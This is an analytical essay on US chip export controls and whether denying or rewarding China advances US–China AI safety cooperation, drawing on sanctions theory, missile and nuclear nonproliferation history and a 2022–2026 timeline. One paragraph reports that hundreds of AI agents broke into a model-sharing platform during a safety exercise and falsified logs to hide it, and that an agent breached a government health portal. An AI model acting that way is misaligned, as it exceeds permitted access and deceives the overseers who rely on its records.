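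Nothing suggests that Beijing is close to such a decision. VandeHei reports that its spy chief, Chen Yixin, has warned about AI mainly as a means of manipulating opinion and threatening the party's rule. But McGuire's plan for maximum pressure depends on Beijing becoming alarmed in this way. He expects a frightened China to ask for terms, whereas Ball's warning suggests it might take greater risks to catch up. No country has yet been in that position with AI, but the nuclear precedents support Ball's view, since neither Stalin nor Mao stopped work on a bomb to negotiate.

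## Denial that can be lifted, and denial with exceptions

American officials have never told Beijing what it would have to do on AI safety to get the best American chips. China could accept every safety proposal Washington has made, and nothing would oblige Washington to change the chip controls. The form that denial takes may therefore affect Beijing's willingness to cooperate more than its severity does. Denial can take three main forms:

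- Permanent denial, in which the denying state names no conditions for relief, or names ones its rival could never meet. The rival has every reason to build substitutes, smuggle and hide what it has. Its only reason to accept limits is fear of the leader, which is what McGuire relies on.
- Conditional denial, in which the denying state promises relief if its rival meets certain terms. The rival has a reason to meet them if it believes the promise. It may also meet them only on paper, or hold back cooperation it would have offered anyway so that it has something to sell.
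- Denial with exceptions, in which a state withholds whatever would make its rival more capable but shares technology that would make the rival's systems safer. The rival gives up nothing in return, so the exception buys no concession. It does keep safety experts in contact, and it is some evidence that the denying state cares about safety.

In the worked example given earlier, China's choice can depend on whether Beijing believes Washington would keep a promise to supply chips. Where denial also soured relations, racing was worth 31 to China and an agreement 28, so China raced. Suppose that signing also brought chips worth 10. If Beijing thought Washington had an even chance of delivering them, the agreement would be worth 33 and China would sign. If it put the chance at 20%, the agreement would be worth 30 and China would still race, even though the controls are equally severe in both cases.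 This calculation leaves out the fact that the chips would also help China cheat.

### Why rivals concede less

*The Sanctions Paradox* (Drezner 1999) explains why a state gets so little from pressing a rival. It compares two cases from the early 1990s. United Nations sanctions cost Iraq about half its pre-war national product, but on their own they never made Saddam Hussein give way. The United States withheld $10 billion in loan guarantees from Israel, a much smaller penalty, and a new Israeli government agreed to stop building new settlements in the occupied territories.

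In Drezner's theory, a government that gives in to pressure loses what the other side demanded, and it also enters the next dispute weaker and with a reputation for backing down. A government that expects few disputes can ignore the second loss. Suppose sanctions would do a state 10 units of harm and conceding would do 7. An ally of the country threatening sanctions would concede. A rival might add 5 for the damage to its position in later disputes, raising the harm of conceding to 12, so it would resist the same demand.

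Expecting conflict also makes the state imposing the sanctions more eager to use them, because it too cares more about relative gains. Governments therefore press hardest on the states from which they can expect the smallest concessions. Drezner still expects rivals to make moderate concessions when the sanctions hurt the target much more than the sender, and minor ones when the difference is small. In *Conflict expectations and the paradox of economic coercion* (1998), he reports that statistical tests strongly support the theory.

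Threats seem to work better than sanctions already in force. Sanctions reduce trade for both sides, so a government that would rather concede than suffer them has good reason to concede before they begin. Drezner (2003), in *The Hidden Hand of Economic Coercion*, tested this on 195 American disputes over trade barriers, labour standards and the environment. In 69% of them the United States threatened sanctions but never imposed them, and it won significant concessions in two-thirds of those cases. Where it did impose sanctions, it succeeded in 42% of cases.

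The governments that held out were probably more stubborn from the start, so the gap does not show that Washington would have won more from the same governments by threatening for longer. None of the 195 disputes was about security, although Drezner argues that security bargaining works in much the same way. One of his security examples is from 1990, when President Bush linked a trade agreement to a promise by Mikhail Gorbachev not to use force in Lithuania. Drezner counts this as a success, but Soviet troops killed fourteen people in Vilnius in January 1991.

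Washington can no longer threaten to restrict the chips it already controls. It can still threaten to close the remaining routes to them, or it can offer to ease the controls. That offer loses value as China builds substitutes, and Beijing's block on the H200 suggests that it has already lost most of its value for some chips.

### Missiles for Pakistan, satellites for China

The closest precedent is the American campaign to stop China from selling missiles and nuclear technology to other countries. Medeiros (2002), in *Integrating a Rising Power into Global Nonproliferation Regimes*, reconstructed that campaign from more than 40 interviews with Chinese officials and scholars and more than 30 on the American side. He later turned the work into a book, *Reluctant Restraint*.

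The missile dispute began with Silkworm anti-ship missiles that China had sold to Iran. After one hit an American-flagged tanker in October 1987, Washington suspended a planned easing of controls on high-technology exports to China. Chinese officials denied the sales even when an American diplomat showed their foreign minister satellite photographs of the missiles being loaded. In March 1988 the minister said publicly that China had taken strict measures to keep the missiles from reaching Iran, and Washington lifted the suspension.

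That same month, American officials learned that China had sold Saudi Arabia about 30 DF-3 missiles, with a range of 2,650 kilometres. This time Washington offered a reward. In September 1988 the defence secretary, Frank Carlucci, told Deng Xiaoping that the United States would let Chinese rockets launch American satellites. Deng promised restraint, and Carlucci said Deng had privately ruled out further sales of intermediate-range missiles to the Middle East.

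Washington hoped that income from launches would replace income from missiles. A launch earned $15 million to $30 million, while the DF-3 sale to Saudi Arabia reportedly earned close to $3 billion, about as much as a hundred launches at the higher price. The launch fees also went to aerospace firms, not to the army-owned company that had sold the DF-3s. But those firms had missiles of their own to sell, so the launch income had some chance of influencing them.

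Nobody had agreed what "intermediate-range" meant, and the aerospace firms were already marketing two shorter-range missiles, the M-9 to Syria and the M-11 to Pakistan. A declassified American cable from February 1989 shows that officials wanted China to say explicitly that its promise covered every missile with a range above 300 kilometres, but they did not get that assurance.

The figure came from the Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR), an informal arrangement among supplier states to restrict missiles able to carry 500 kilograms at least 300 kilometres. China gave the M-11's range as 290 kilometres with an 800-kilogram payload, and so claimed the limits did not cover it. Washington said they did, because the missile would fly further with a lighter payload.

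In June 1991 President Bush barred American sales of missile-related goods to two Chinese firms, blocked some computer exports and stopped new satellite licences. He offered to lift the sanctions if China adopted the MTCR's limits. In November the secretary of state, James Baker, went to Beijing and got China to promise this, but Chinese negotiators insisted on the wording "intends to observe" instead of "will observe". Baker told Congress that the promise covered both the M-9 and M-11 missiles. Years later he admitted that it probably did not cover the M-11. The sanctions ended in February 1992, after China confirmed the promise in a letter.

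Medeiros thinks the sanctions mattered mainly because Deng wanted to end China's isolation after the killings around Tiananmen Square in 1989 and restart his economic reforms. The American demand came when he needed visible results from a policy of engagement.

The arrangement lasted seven months. In September 1992 Bush agreed to sell Taiwan 150 F-16 fighters, which Beijing regarded as a breach of a 1982 American promise to reduce such sales gradually. After that, Medeiros finds, China treated its missile promises as part of a wider political bargain. It exported forbidden items or suspended talks when Washington offended it, and made concessions when it wanted better relations. Washington had kept its side of the missile deal by lifting the sanctions, but Beijing also took into account American conduct on other issues.

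### Which promises held

China kept its nuclear promises better. In the early 1980s American negotiators told China they expected it to join the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear plants, before any nuclear trade. It joined in 1984. The two governments signed a nuclear cooperation agreement in 1985, but Congress would not let American firms use it until the president certified that China was not helping other countries to build weapons. No president did so until 1998, so for thirteen years Washington could still offer nuclear trade as a reward.

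The most effective threat was one Washington never carried out. In 1996 American officials learned that a Chinese state company had sold Pakistan about 5,000 ring magnets, which are parts for machines that enrich uranium. They threatened sanctions, and in May China publicly promised not to help nuclear plants outside international inspection.

| Year | What China promised | What Washington did | What followed |
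|---|---|---|---|
| 1988 | No more Silkworms for Iran | Lifted its penalty on high-technology exports | Those sales stopped, but Iran later bought other Chinese anti-ship missiles |
| 1988 | No more medium-range missiles for the Middle East | Allowed satellite launches | China cancelled the M-9 sale to Syria in the early 1990s |
| 1991–92 | To observe the MTCR's limits | Lifted the 1991 sanctions | American intelligence agencies stated in 1999 that Pakistan had M-11s |
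| 1994 | No exports of complete missiles above the limits | Lifted sanctions imposed in 1993 | Firms went on selling parts and production equipment |
| 1996 | No help to nuclear plants outside inspection | Threatened sanctions but imposed none | Largely held |
| 1997 | No new nuclear cooperation with Iran | Brought the 1985 agreement into use | Largely held |
| 2000 | No more exports of missile technology, and published export rules | Waived new sanctions | China published the rules in 2002, but exports of parts continued |

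Medeiros reports that by the early 2000s China exported few nuclear goods, and that these were subject to international inspection. Chinese firms still gave substantial help to missile programmes in Pakistan and Iran. Later testimony in the Wisconsin Project's *Hearing on “China’s Nuclear Forces”* describes organisations in China as a continuing source of nuclear and missile items for countries of concern.

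American pressure was similar in the two cases, so other factors must account for much of the difference. Medeiros gives several. Chinese officials had come to accept that the spread of nuclear weapons was bad for China, but they saw missiles as ordinary weapons, less dangerous than the strike aircraft that Washington sold freely. The nuclear industry was small, centralised and eager for foreign trade, while the aerospace industry was large and short of money. China's leaders also had little control over some of the missile sellers, because sons and sons-in-law of senior figures ran them.

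Pressure still had some effect. Medeiros points out that almost nobody inside China wanted limits on missile exports, so the limits China did adopt are hard to explain without American influence. China had its own reasons to change its nuclear policy, but he thinks American diplomacy made the changes faster and deeper, and was central to China's limits on nuclear trade with Algeria, Iran and Pakistan. His book also concludes that American diplomacy played a significant and lasting part, according to the summary in the Rising Powers Initiative's *Reluctant Restraint*.

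Denial and reward are hard to separate in this record, because Washington usually rewarded China by lifting a penalty it had imposed for that purpose. Among the other rewards, the satellite launches secured a vague promise from China, and the nuclear agreement helped secure a firm one on Iran. In each case the conditions were narrow, and relief usually followed within months.

The history also fits Drezner's theory fairly well. In 1988, when the two countries were still informal partners against the Soviet Union, a light penalty was enough. After 1989 Washington used heavier sanctions and got carefully hedged promises. But by then it was also asking for more, a general commitment rather than an end to particular sales, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of worse relations.

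After a Chinese rocket carrying an American-built satellite crashed in 1996, engineers from two American companies helped to investigate, and a congressional inquiry concluded that their advice could improve Chinese missiles. Congress tightened the licensing rules, and launches of American satellites on Chinese rockets soon stopped. The satellite licences, a reward meant to reduce the spread of missiles, may thus have made China's own missiles more reliable. Beijing also learned from their withdrawal that Congress could cancel what a president had granted.

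All of these promises concerned what China sold to others, not its own arsenal. The nearest equivalent in AI would be the kind of limit Mallaby suggested on powerful models that anyone can download, with China getting chips in return.

### Nuclear locks for Moscow but not for Beijing

In the 1960s, Washington gave Moscow the basic designs for permissive action links, coded locks that guard nuclear weapons against a rogue officer or a thief. The locks don't increase a weapon's range or power, so Washington gained from its enemy having them.

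Washington did not share its nuclear weapon locks with China or Pakistan. RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) attributes much of the difference from the Soviet case to earlier contact. American and Soviet experts had dealt with each other before, while the lack of such a history impeded cooperation with China and Pakistan, even though circumstances tended to favour sharing. American policymakers also feared that a Pakistani government confident in its locks would keep its weapons closer to readiness, raising the overall risk.

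Contact between experts takes years to build and can end quickly. American and Chinese weapons laboratories began working together in the mid-1990s on protecting and accounting for nuclear material. The work ended after 1998, when Congress investigated alleged Chinese spying at the American laboratories.

RAND warns that AI safety technology is often harder to share than the coded lock, because many of the methods that make a model safer can also make it more capable:

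- Reinforcement learning from human feedback trains a model to give answers that people rate highly. It can make a model refuse dangerous requests, but it can equally train it to repeat Communist Party ideology.
- A test that measures whether a model can attack computer networks could serve as training material for teaching it to do so.
- Interpretability research tries to explain what happens inside a model. It has occasionally inspired more efficient designs, which are most useful to developers short of chips.

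The concern about Pakistan also applies, because an army would be more willing to put a more reliable AI system in its weapons. RAND accepts that Chinese researchers would probably discover most of these methods anyway, but thinks a delay of even a few months could matter if AI progress accelerates.

It therefore recommends that officials start with subjects that reveal little about how to build models, such as risk management, accident reporting, and "red lines" that would call for extra caution. The Americans could also learn from discussing accidents, because all three of the Chinese AI regulations then in force required some form of incident reporting. That would make the exchange easier to defend in Congress than one that benefited only China.

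One lock is weak evidence for a general rule, and RAND does not claim that sharing it made Moscow more willing to accept limits. An exception for safety technology would probably do most to reduce suspicion, because a government that only wanted to hold China back would have no reason to make one. But it would offer little to a Chinese negotiator who wants chips. The exception would also have to cover Z.ai and the Beijing Academy, which are on the Entity List but among the Chinese organisations best placed to use safety technology.

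### Trading computing power for verified safety

Several proposals would make access to chips conditional on safety. After the Geneva talks of 2024, an article in The Diplomat suggested that China might win back access to advanced chips by showing a credible commitment to reducing AI risks. It said China could use the extra compute for testing and safety research, which would not necessarily speed up the development of its best models. The claim about development is doubtful, because a laboratory that receives chips for testing can move its other chips to training. The article conceded that Washington might refuse to ease the controls whatever China did, since they serve other aims.

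*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) proposes a more formal scheme. Each government would regulate its own frontier developers, and an international agency would certify that it did so properly. Under a "Secure Chips Agreement", a state without certified regulation could not import advanced chips. The agreement would start with a registry that gives each chip a unique identity. Random audits would then check where the chips were, and later chips would have built-in monitoring features.

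Belfield, a researcher at the University of Cambridge, thinks this could be easier to enforce than controls on nuclear goods. Each controlled nuclear item has between 6 and 59 manufacturers worldwide, while many steps in making AI chips depend on one to three companies. His plan also includes a joint American and allied project to train frontier models, and the plan's last step is agreements with adversaries. He expects the institutions to take years or decades to build. By then, China may make enough chips of its own to do without the reward.

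The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American organisation, proposes a treaty to halt the development of superintelligence, which it regards as a threat to human survival. Members would gather their AI chips into monitored clusters and could use the coalition's computing power for approved purposes. States outside the treaty would get neither chips nor the machines to make them. A member that wanted to leave would have to spend twelve months helping to disable its clusters.

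Under MIRI's plan, China would join early and help deny chips to others, giving it a large stake in the arrangement. But Beijing would first have to accept a halt and inspections, and few governments have shown interest in either.

Critics of such trades object that Washington cannot take relief back. Chips already in China will work for years, while Beijing can expel an inspector in a day. MIRI answers that chips wear out and become obsolete, so a state that loses its supply gradually loses its advantage. That loss could be slow enough for the state to train several generations of models in the meantime.

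Renting out chips would solve most of this problem. If Chinese laboratories used American chips in data centres abroad, the owners could cut the laboratories off within hours and check how much computing power each job used. Washington already requires a licence for large rentals of this kind, so it could attach safety conditions to the licences without a treaty. It still could not take back a model that a laboratory had already trained. Beijing would have to let its best laboratories depend on a supplier that could cut off access at any moment, and on machines whose owners might see their work.

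Another objection is that trading chips for safety would give China a reason to withhold cooperation that it would otherwise give. The missile record lends this some support, since Washington repeatedly gave relief in return for promises about much the same exports. Singer and McGuire oppose easing the controls in return for promises.

Both objections are strongest against a large bargain that relies on a promise, and weaker against a small one in which Beijing acts first or each side delivers in stages. Washington could, for example, license a Chinese laboratory to rent a fixed amount of computing power for a year, on condition that outside testers examine its next model before release. The conditions would have to be much clearer than those Carlucci and Baker accepted, with agreed definitions and a written list of what counts as a breach. They would also have to concern safety alone. Washington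 justifies the chip controls largely by China's military use of AI, and a laboratory that passed every test for loss of control could still be working for the army.

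## The record since October 2022

Washington has tightened or eased its chip controls at least nine times since October 2022, but it has never made a change depend on what China did about AI safety. It has therefore not tested a deal that trades chips for cooperation on safety. The table makes a rougher comparison, between each change in the controls and what Beijing did on AI safety in the following months. The last column gives the rung of the ladder that China reached: talking (1), making pledges (2), sharing information (3), accepting limits (4) or accepting verification (5).

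| Date | Change to the controls | What China did on AI safety | Rung |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 October 2022 | Tightened: advanced chips and chipmaking machines | Endorsed a call to action on military AI in The Hague, February 2023 | 2 |
| 17 October 2023 | Tightened: more chips, and sales through overseas affiliates | Signed the Bletchley declaration and agreed at Woodside to hold talks, November 2023; met American officials in Geneva, May 2024 | 2 and 1 |
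| 16 November 2024 | None at the time | Pledged that humans would control any decision to use nuclear weapons | 2 |
| 2 December 2024 | Tightened: memory for AI chips, and 140 additions to the Entity List | Signed the Paris summit's statement, February 2025 | 2 |
| April and July 2025 | Blocked the H20 chip, then allowed it again | Proposed WAICO, July 2025 | 1 |
| September and October 2025 | Extended the Entity List to subsidiaries, then suspended the extension | Made no new AI safety commitment to Washington | None |
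| December 2025 | Eased: allowed sales of the H200 chip | Announced an AI dialogue with Washington, May 2026 | 1 |
| September 2026 | None at the time | Agreed to set up the dialogue and a channel for reporting AI incidents | 1, with a promise of 3 |
| 16 November 2026 | Tightened: rented computing abroad, and chip sales to five more countries | Agreed on 19 November, by the American account, that humans must be involved in major military decisions | 2 |

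The table omits the January 2025 rule that sorted countries into three groups, because most of it never took effect.

China has not publicly abandoned an AI safety commitment after any tightening of controls. It has also not moved past the second rung after any easing, though the incident channel would reach the third if officials began using it.

### The nuclear pledge and the first three years

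When the first controls came out, the two governments had no AI safety talks for Beijing to break off, so October 2023 is a better test. Washington tightened the rules on 17 October, China signed the Bletchley declaration two weeks later, and two weeks after that Xi agreed at the Woodside summit to hold talks on AI. Beijing had two good opportunities in a month to retaliate by withholding safety talks, and did not use them. But diplomats had spent months preparing the summit, and American officials had told Beijing beforehand that the rules would change, which may have reduced the offence.

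The nuclear pledge came a year later, on 16 November 2024, when Biden and Xi met in Lima two months before Biden left office. They affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons, and said that their countries should develop military AI prudently and responsibly. That May, an American official had publicly urged China and Russia to match the nuclear commitment that the United States, Britain and France had already made. Both governments published the pledge, so neither could easily deny it later. They did not define control, or mention that AI systems used to warn of an attack or recommend a response could mislead the people who make the decision. Neither side can check whether the other is complying.

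Sixteen days later Washington added 140 organisations to the Entity List and restricted exports of high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that AI chips need. Beijing responded the next day by banning exports of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States. It did not renounce the nuclear pledge, and it signed the Paris statement in February. Because it had nothing to gain by renouncing the pledge, its restraint is weak evidence of how it would treat a commitment that required it to give something up.

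In 2025 the two governments fought a trade war that extended to chips. On 29 September Washington extended the Entity List to any company in which listed bodies hold at least half the shares. Ten days later China announced its widest controls yet on exports of rare earths, metals used in magnets and electronics. Trump and Xi met in Busan, South Korea, on 30 October, and each side suspended its new measure for a year. In *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*, a DigiChina forum hosted by Stanford University, the analyst Paul Triolo describes the Busan understanding as a pledge by each side not to take steps the other viewed as a major escalation.

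This is the clearest case of China winning relief from denial, and it did so with rare earths. AI safety played no part in the exchange. Beijing may have concluded that minerals are a better bargaining tool than cooperation on safety. If so, it has less reason to offer limits on AI in return for chips or to withhold safety talks as punishment.

### What easing bought

Washington asked for a share of the revenue both times it reversed course on chip sales to China. In the summer of 2025, the Trump administration let Nvidia resume sales of the H20 and asked for 15% of the revenue. Chinese regulators soon summoned Nvidia to explain alleged security risks in the chip. In December, Trump said Nvidia could also sell the more powerful H200, with 25% going to the US government.

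The Commerce Department reportedly issued licences for the H200, but according to CSIS's *What the Trump-Xi Summit Revealed, and Left Unsaid, About U.S.-China Tech Competition*, no chips had reportedly reached China by May 2026 because the Communist Party restricted purchases. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reported that six months later Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent still saw "a paucity of orders". He thought China was trying to build its own chips and was probably many years behind.

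Chinese companies wanted Nvidia's H200 chip. Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society told DigiChina that leading AI firms need it for work that domestic chips still cannot do, but that security officials in Beijing will accept American chips only as a stopgap. Aidan Powers-Riggs of CSIS added that the H200 would make China's AI industry more dependent on suppliers in Taiwan, which Beijing may find even harder to accept than dependence on Nvidia.

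The H200 decision is a poor test of what easing can achieve. China's compute hardly changed, so the decision didn't show how China would behave with more chips. At most, it tested whether a friendly gesture makes Beijing more cooperative, and no visible cooperation followed for about five months. After Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, the Chinese government announced a dialogue on AI but gave no date. CSIS noted that about a week later Washington had still issued no matching statement.

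China announced the dialogue first, which suggests that it wanted the talks, or at least the credit for them. McGuire has long argued that Beijing asks for safety talks in order to get technology. But the US Trade Representative, Jamieson Greer, said that chip controls had not come up at the summit. He had some reason to play the subject down, since critics at home were watching for concessions. If he was right, Beijing was asking for a dialogue without demanding chips first.

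Alarm about a new American model explains the timing better than the H200 does. Anthropic had released Mythos to selected partners the month before. Lee says Chinese officials first dismissed it as hype or a pretext for shutting China out, then began to worry that American firms could build powerful hacking tools, keep them from China, and leave Chinese telephone networks and logistics systems exposed. The case for denial depends on this fear of the leader in AI, but here the fear came from a private company's limited release, four months after Washington had loosened a control.

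### The dialogue and the incident channel

On 24 September 2026, during Xi's state visit to Washington, China's Commerce Ministry said that Chinese and US trade teams had held a first dialogue on AI as part of their eighth round of trade talks, according to Yicai. Vice-Premier He Lifeng and Bessent led it, the Taiwanese outlet United Daily News reported, whereas diplomats and security officials had run the 2024 Geneva meeting. The officials who discuss AI now also bargain over tariffs and rare earths. This could make it easier to exchange chips for safety commitments, but it could also make it easier for a tariff dispute to stop the AI talks.

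Each government published its own account at the end of the visit. The American one is the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026). *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), from the news site ChinaTechNews, quotes both. According to both accounts, the two countries set up a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits, with another exchange by or in November, and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. The White House called the technology "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for it, while Beijing called it "AI". The summit produced no major breakthroughs, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026), though analysts thought the working groups could help keep disputes from escalating.

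The incident channel is a response to accidents that had already happened. According to VOA, nearly 700 agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own) built on OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a safety exercise and falsified logs to try to hide the intrusion. Australia later said that an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal. The researcher Christopher LaRoche, quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, asked how either government could assure the other that such an intrusion was not a deliberate attack.

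The published sentences do not define an incident or specify who would take the call. Triolo told VOA that each government would first have to make its own companies report serious incidents, and the two would then need to agree on a threshold for notifying each other. Kyle Chan of Brookings expects the two governments to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. His colleague Melanie Sisson distinguishes accidents during research from deliberate attacks that use AI, and thinks any incident involving nuclear command systems should quickly reach both presidents.

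An honest report from the Chinese side could also reveal which foreign data centre an agent was running in, so the chip controls discourage this kind of sharing too. Triolo thinks the channel could stay useful in tense periods, but that how long it lasts depends on how the two sides protect sensitive information.

McGuire said after the September summit that its limited results may be close to the most the relationship allows, because China is near enough to believe it can catch up. Chan argues in The Straits Times that talks are possible partly because Trump is confident in the American lead and can approve them without fearing that he is giving something away. But Chan considers an AI arms control treaty very unlikely for the foreseeable future. His account is some evidence against the prediction that a country with a comfortable lead loses interest in talks, at least when they require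 it to give up so little, but it doesn't show how being behind has affected Beijing.

### November 2026

In a speech nine days before the next summit, Bessent said Washington wanted it to lead the two governments to share methods of testing advanced models and set up a direct channel for alerts about serious incidents, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Two days later, an editorial in China Daily, a state newspaper, welcomed more dialogue but accused Washington of contradicting itself by promoting cooperation on AI while restricting high-technology exports to China.

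On 16 November the Commerce Department issued its rule on rented computing, which gave overseas data centres that serve Chinese AI companies 90 days to obtain licences. The department also began to require licences for advanced chips going to Singapore, Thailand, Malaysia, Indonesia and Brazil, where it saw a high risk of illegal resale, according to Global Times.

American politics explains the timing better than anything China had done on AI safety. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive and the industry's most prominent opponent of the controls, had just resigned in a personal scandal, and a leading Democratic senator was accusing the Commerce Department of letting chips through. The department said it had written the rule at the direction of the Treasury and the National Security Council. Politico reported that Bessent, who also leads the American side of the AI dialogue, had pushed it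 through.

The Chinese Commerce Ministry expressed "strong dissatisfaction and firm opposition" the next day, according to The Straits Times' *China warns US of retaliation over new AI chip restrictions*. It said the rule went against the two leaders' understandings, and it threatened countermeasures if Washington persisted. The Foreign Ministry called the rule economic coercion. In their reported statements, neither ministry threatened to call off the AI talks.

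Trump landed in Shenzhen on 18 November, and Xi broke nearly five decades of precedent by greeting him at the airport, according to a Bloomberg report carried by NDTV. They met for about an hour on 19 November, during the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation summit. Xi said the two sides should manage disagreements they could not resolve immediately, so that conflicts did not escalate.

According to the Chinese account of the meeting, which Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) took from Xinhua, Xi called for closer coordination to guard against AI's safety risks and keep AI under human control. Washington had published no account when Bloomberg's report appeared. Bessent gave the American version on 20 November, telling CNBC that the presidents had agreed that AI should not be "autonomous for major military actions".

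Nobody has put that agreement in writing. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that none of the statements released after the talks included it, and the Czech news site Volny notes that the Chinese foreign ministry mentioned human control but no limits on military systems. Bessent's wording shifted between "any military decisions" and major ones. Volny observes that the agreement could require a commander to approve each strike or only the operation as a whole. Neither government has explained how it would monitor compliance, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*.

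The Shenzhen understanding covers far more than the nuclear pledge of 2024 but binds China less. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that China's army has sought to use AI to make decisions faster than its enemies. A firm rule that humans must take part in every major decision would make the army give up some of that speed, whereas the nuclear pledge probably required it to give up nothing. In 2024 China published the sentence it had agreed to, but in 2026 it published a general remark by Xi and could say later that it never accepted Bessent's version. The entry in the table is based on one American official's television interview.

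China's other dealings with Washington that week were calm. Military officers from the two countries met in Shanghai from 18 to 20 November to discuss how to avoid dangerous encounters at sea and in the air (The Korea Times, *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says*, 2026). These maritime safety talks were among the meetings China cancelled in August 2022 over Nancy Pelosi's visit to Taiwan, but in 2026 they began two days after the new chip rule.

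China did raise export controls alongside AI safety with the Netherlands, where it had a better chance of getting them eased. After the new rule, the two countries issued a joint statement that supported international rules for military AI and a role for the United Nations. The statement also stressed the importance of continued dialogue on export controls, according to a South China Morning Post report summarised by the Egyptian site El Balad. The Dutch government decides whether ASML may sell its machines to China, and its foreign minister had spoken against an American bill to tighten restrictions on those sales. Still, joint statements often list unrelated matters, so China may not have been linking the two subjects.

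Beijing also had a stronger measure available, because its suspension of the 2024 ban on exporting gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States was about to expire. Alicia Garcia Herrero, an economist at the bank Natixis, told Bloomberg that China should hold off on reimposing its rare earth controls and work on the friendlier members of Trump's team, because "China needs to stop this spiral of additional export controls". If she is right about Beijing's thinking, fear of further denial made China more accommodating that week. This would fit Drezner's finding that threats work better than sanctions already in force. But Beijing wanted to protect its relationship with Trump, and it was warmer towards him than towards any proposal on AI.

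### Whether the dialogue has met

Officials and journalists have used the word "first" for three different meetings. The 2024 Geneva meeting was the first official exchange on AI. China's Commerce Ministry called the exchange during the September 2026 trade talks the first, and on 17 November Bloomberg still described the coming talks as the first on AI safety. By the Chinese account, then, the new dialogue has met once, with little public record.

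United Daily News reported that the two sides had confirmed 27 November for the next round of AI talks and were settling the agenda and participants. Three days before that date, Abiri suggested in the Chinese magazine Caixin that the two governments go on to discuss what developers must do before releasing a system, which could lead towards the fourth rung. By 3 December neither government appeared to have announced that the meeting had happened. They may have postponed it, which would be the first sign that the new chip rule had set back the talks. They may also have met quietly, since China disclosed the September exchange only afterwards.

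American officials spent the following days trying to reassure Beijing while keeping the rule. On 1 December Elbridge Colby, now the Pentagon's top policy official, said that the United States was not "pursuing the strangulation of China" and wanted strategic stability. Trump had told reporters on 20 November that the two countries could build AI safeguards together, but he also said "Whoever wins SI wins", according to Global Times' *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties* (2026). He said he would keep the limits on advanced chips and might sell only older ones.

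The presidents plan to meet for the fourth time in 2026 at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December. The trade truce runs until 10 January 2027, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, and the 90-day period for overseas data centres ends in mid-February. The February deadline will be a second test of whether China will buy the H200, because Chinese laboratories that lose rented chips will need others, and the H200 is the best they can legally buy. If orders stay low, Beijing has probably decided to do without American chips, and Washington can offer little by selling older models. If orders rise, the earlier refusal depended on access to rented chips, and an offer of chips could still be worth something to China.

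### What the table cannot show

Six of the nine changes to the controls fall between December 2024 and December 2025. Anything China did that year, such as proposing WAICO, came within months of both a tightening and an easing, so supporters and critics of the controls can each attribute it to whichever change fits their argument.

A change of government in Washington explains much of the gap in bilateral talks during 2025. Until January 2025, China was dealing with an American administration interested in AI safety. By Gewirtz's account, the Trump administration then would not consider talks until Mythos alarmed it. China's willingness may have stayed the same throughout. Trump still opposes what he calls "any form of globalist regulation", so the United States has not offered China binding limits.

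Three other developments in 2026 would each have encouraged talks on AI without any change to the chip controls. Mythos appeared in April, the agent incidents followed in the summer, and the trade truce lasted all year. The truce rested partly on China's power to cut off rare earths. Being able to hurt American industry strengthened China's position, and may have made it more comfortable negotiating while it was behind in technology.

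The timing of the steps in the table matches presidential meetings more closely than it matches the controls. The American and Chinese presidents have met in person seven times since October 2022, in Bali, Woodside, Lima, Busan, Beijing, Washington and Shenzhen. Five of those meetings produced an announcement about AI, and every bilateral step in the table came from one of them or from preparations for the next. Leaders need something to announce, and a dialogue or a sentence about human control is easy to provide. They also tend to meet when relations are improving, so it is hard to say whether the summits caused the cooperation or only provided the occasion for it.

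The most serious limit on the comparison is that the cooperation it covers required little of China. A government might agree to talk and to issue general pledges whether it felt cornered, resentful or content. Denial could have greatly reduced or greatly increased Beijing's willingness to accept limits on its laboratories, and the table would look the same, because nobody has offered China an agreement on such limits. The table also leaves out any hidden effects denial may have had, such as a laboratory's decision not to tell foreigners what hardware it uses.

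### How each side reads it

Supporters of denial can point out that Beijing went ahead with the Bletchley and Woodside meetings within a month of one tightening of controls, and welcomed Trump the day after threatening to retaliate for another. In their view, easing controls brought no identifiable benefit, while an American model that China could not match got Beijing's attention within weeks. Beall drew much the same lesson from his visit in April 2026.

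McGuire cannot easily cite these results as support for his theory, because he expects pressure to work only once the American lead is far longer than it is now. By that reasoning, something other than a hopeless position led to the promises in the table, and they would have been equally likely if the controls had done little. Supporters can reply that Mythos made the lead feel larger to Beijing than it was. That is plausible, but it would mean that Beijing was responding to a single model, after four years of chip controls had failed to have the same effect.

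Critics of the controls note that after four years of denial, China has accepted no limits on its laboratories and no inspections, and the latest understanding is unwritten. The bilateral commitment with the clearest text, the nuclear pledge, came in the fourteen months between October 2023 and December 2024, when Washington tightened controls, and the progress of 2026 came during a truce. Critics also blame the controls for China's refusal of the H200, arguing that Beijing no longer trusts the supply and so no longer wants what Washington could offer.

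The quiet fourteen months are weaker evidence for the critics than they seem, because the controls stayed fully in force throughout. The absence of limits also matches China's conduct in earlier arms control, when it avoided restrictions on its own weapons until it had the designs it wanted. Critics would have to show that Beijing was ready to go further on AI before October 2022, but the two governments were hardly discussing AI then.

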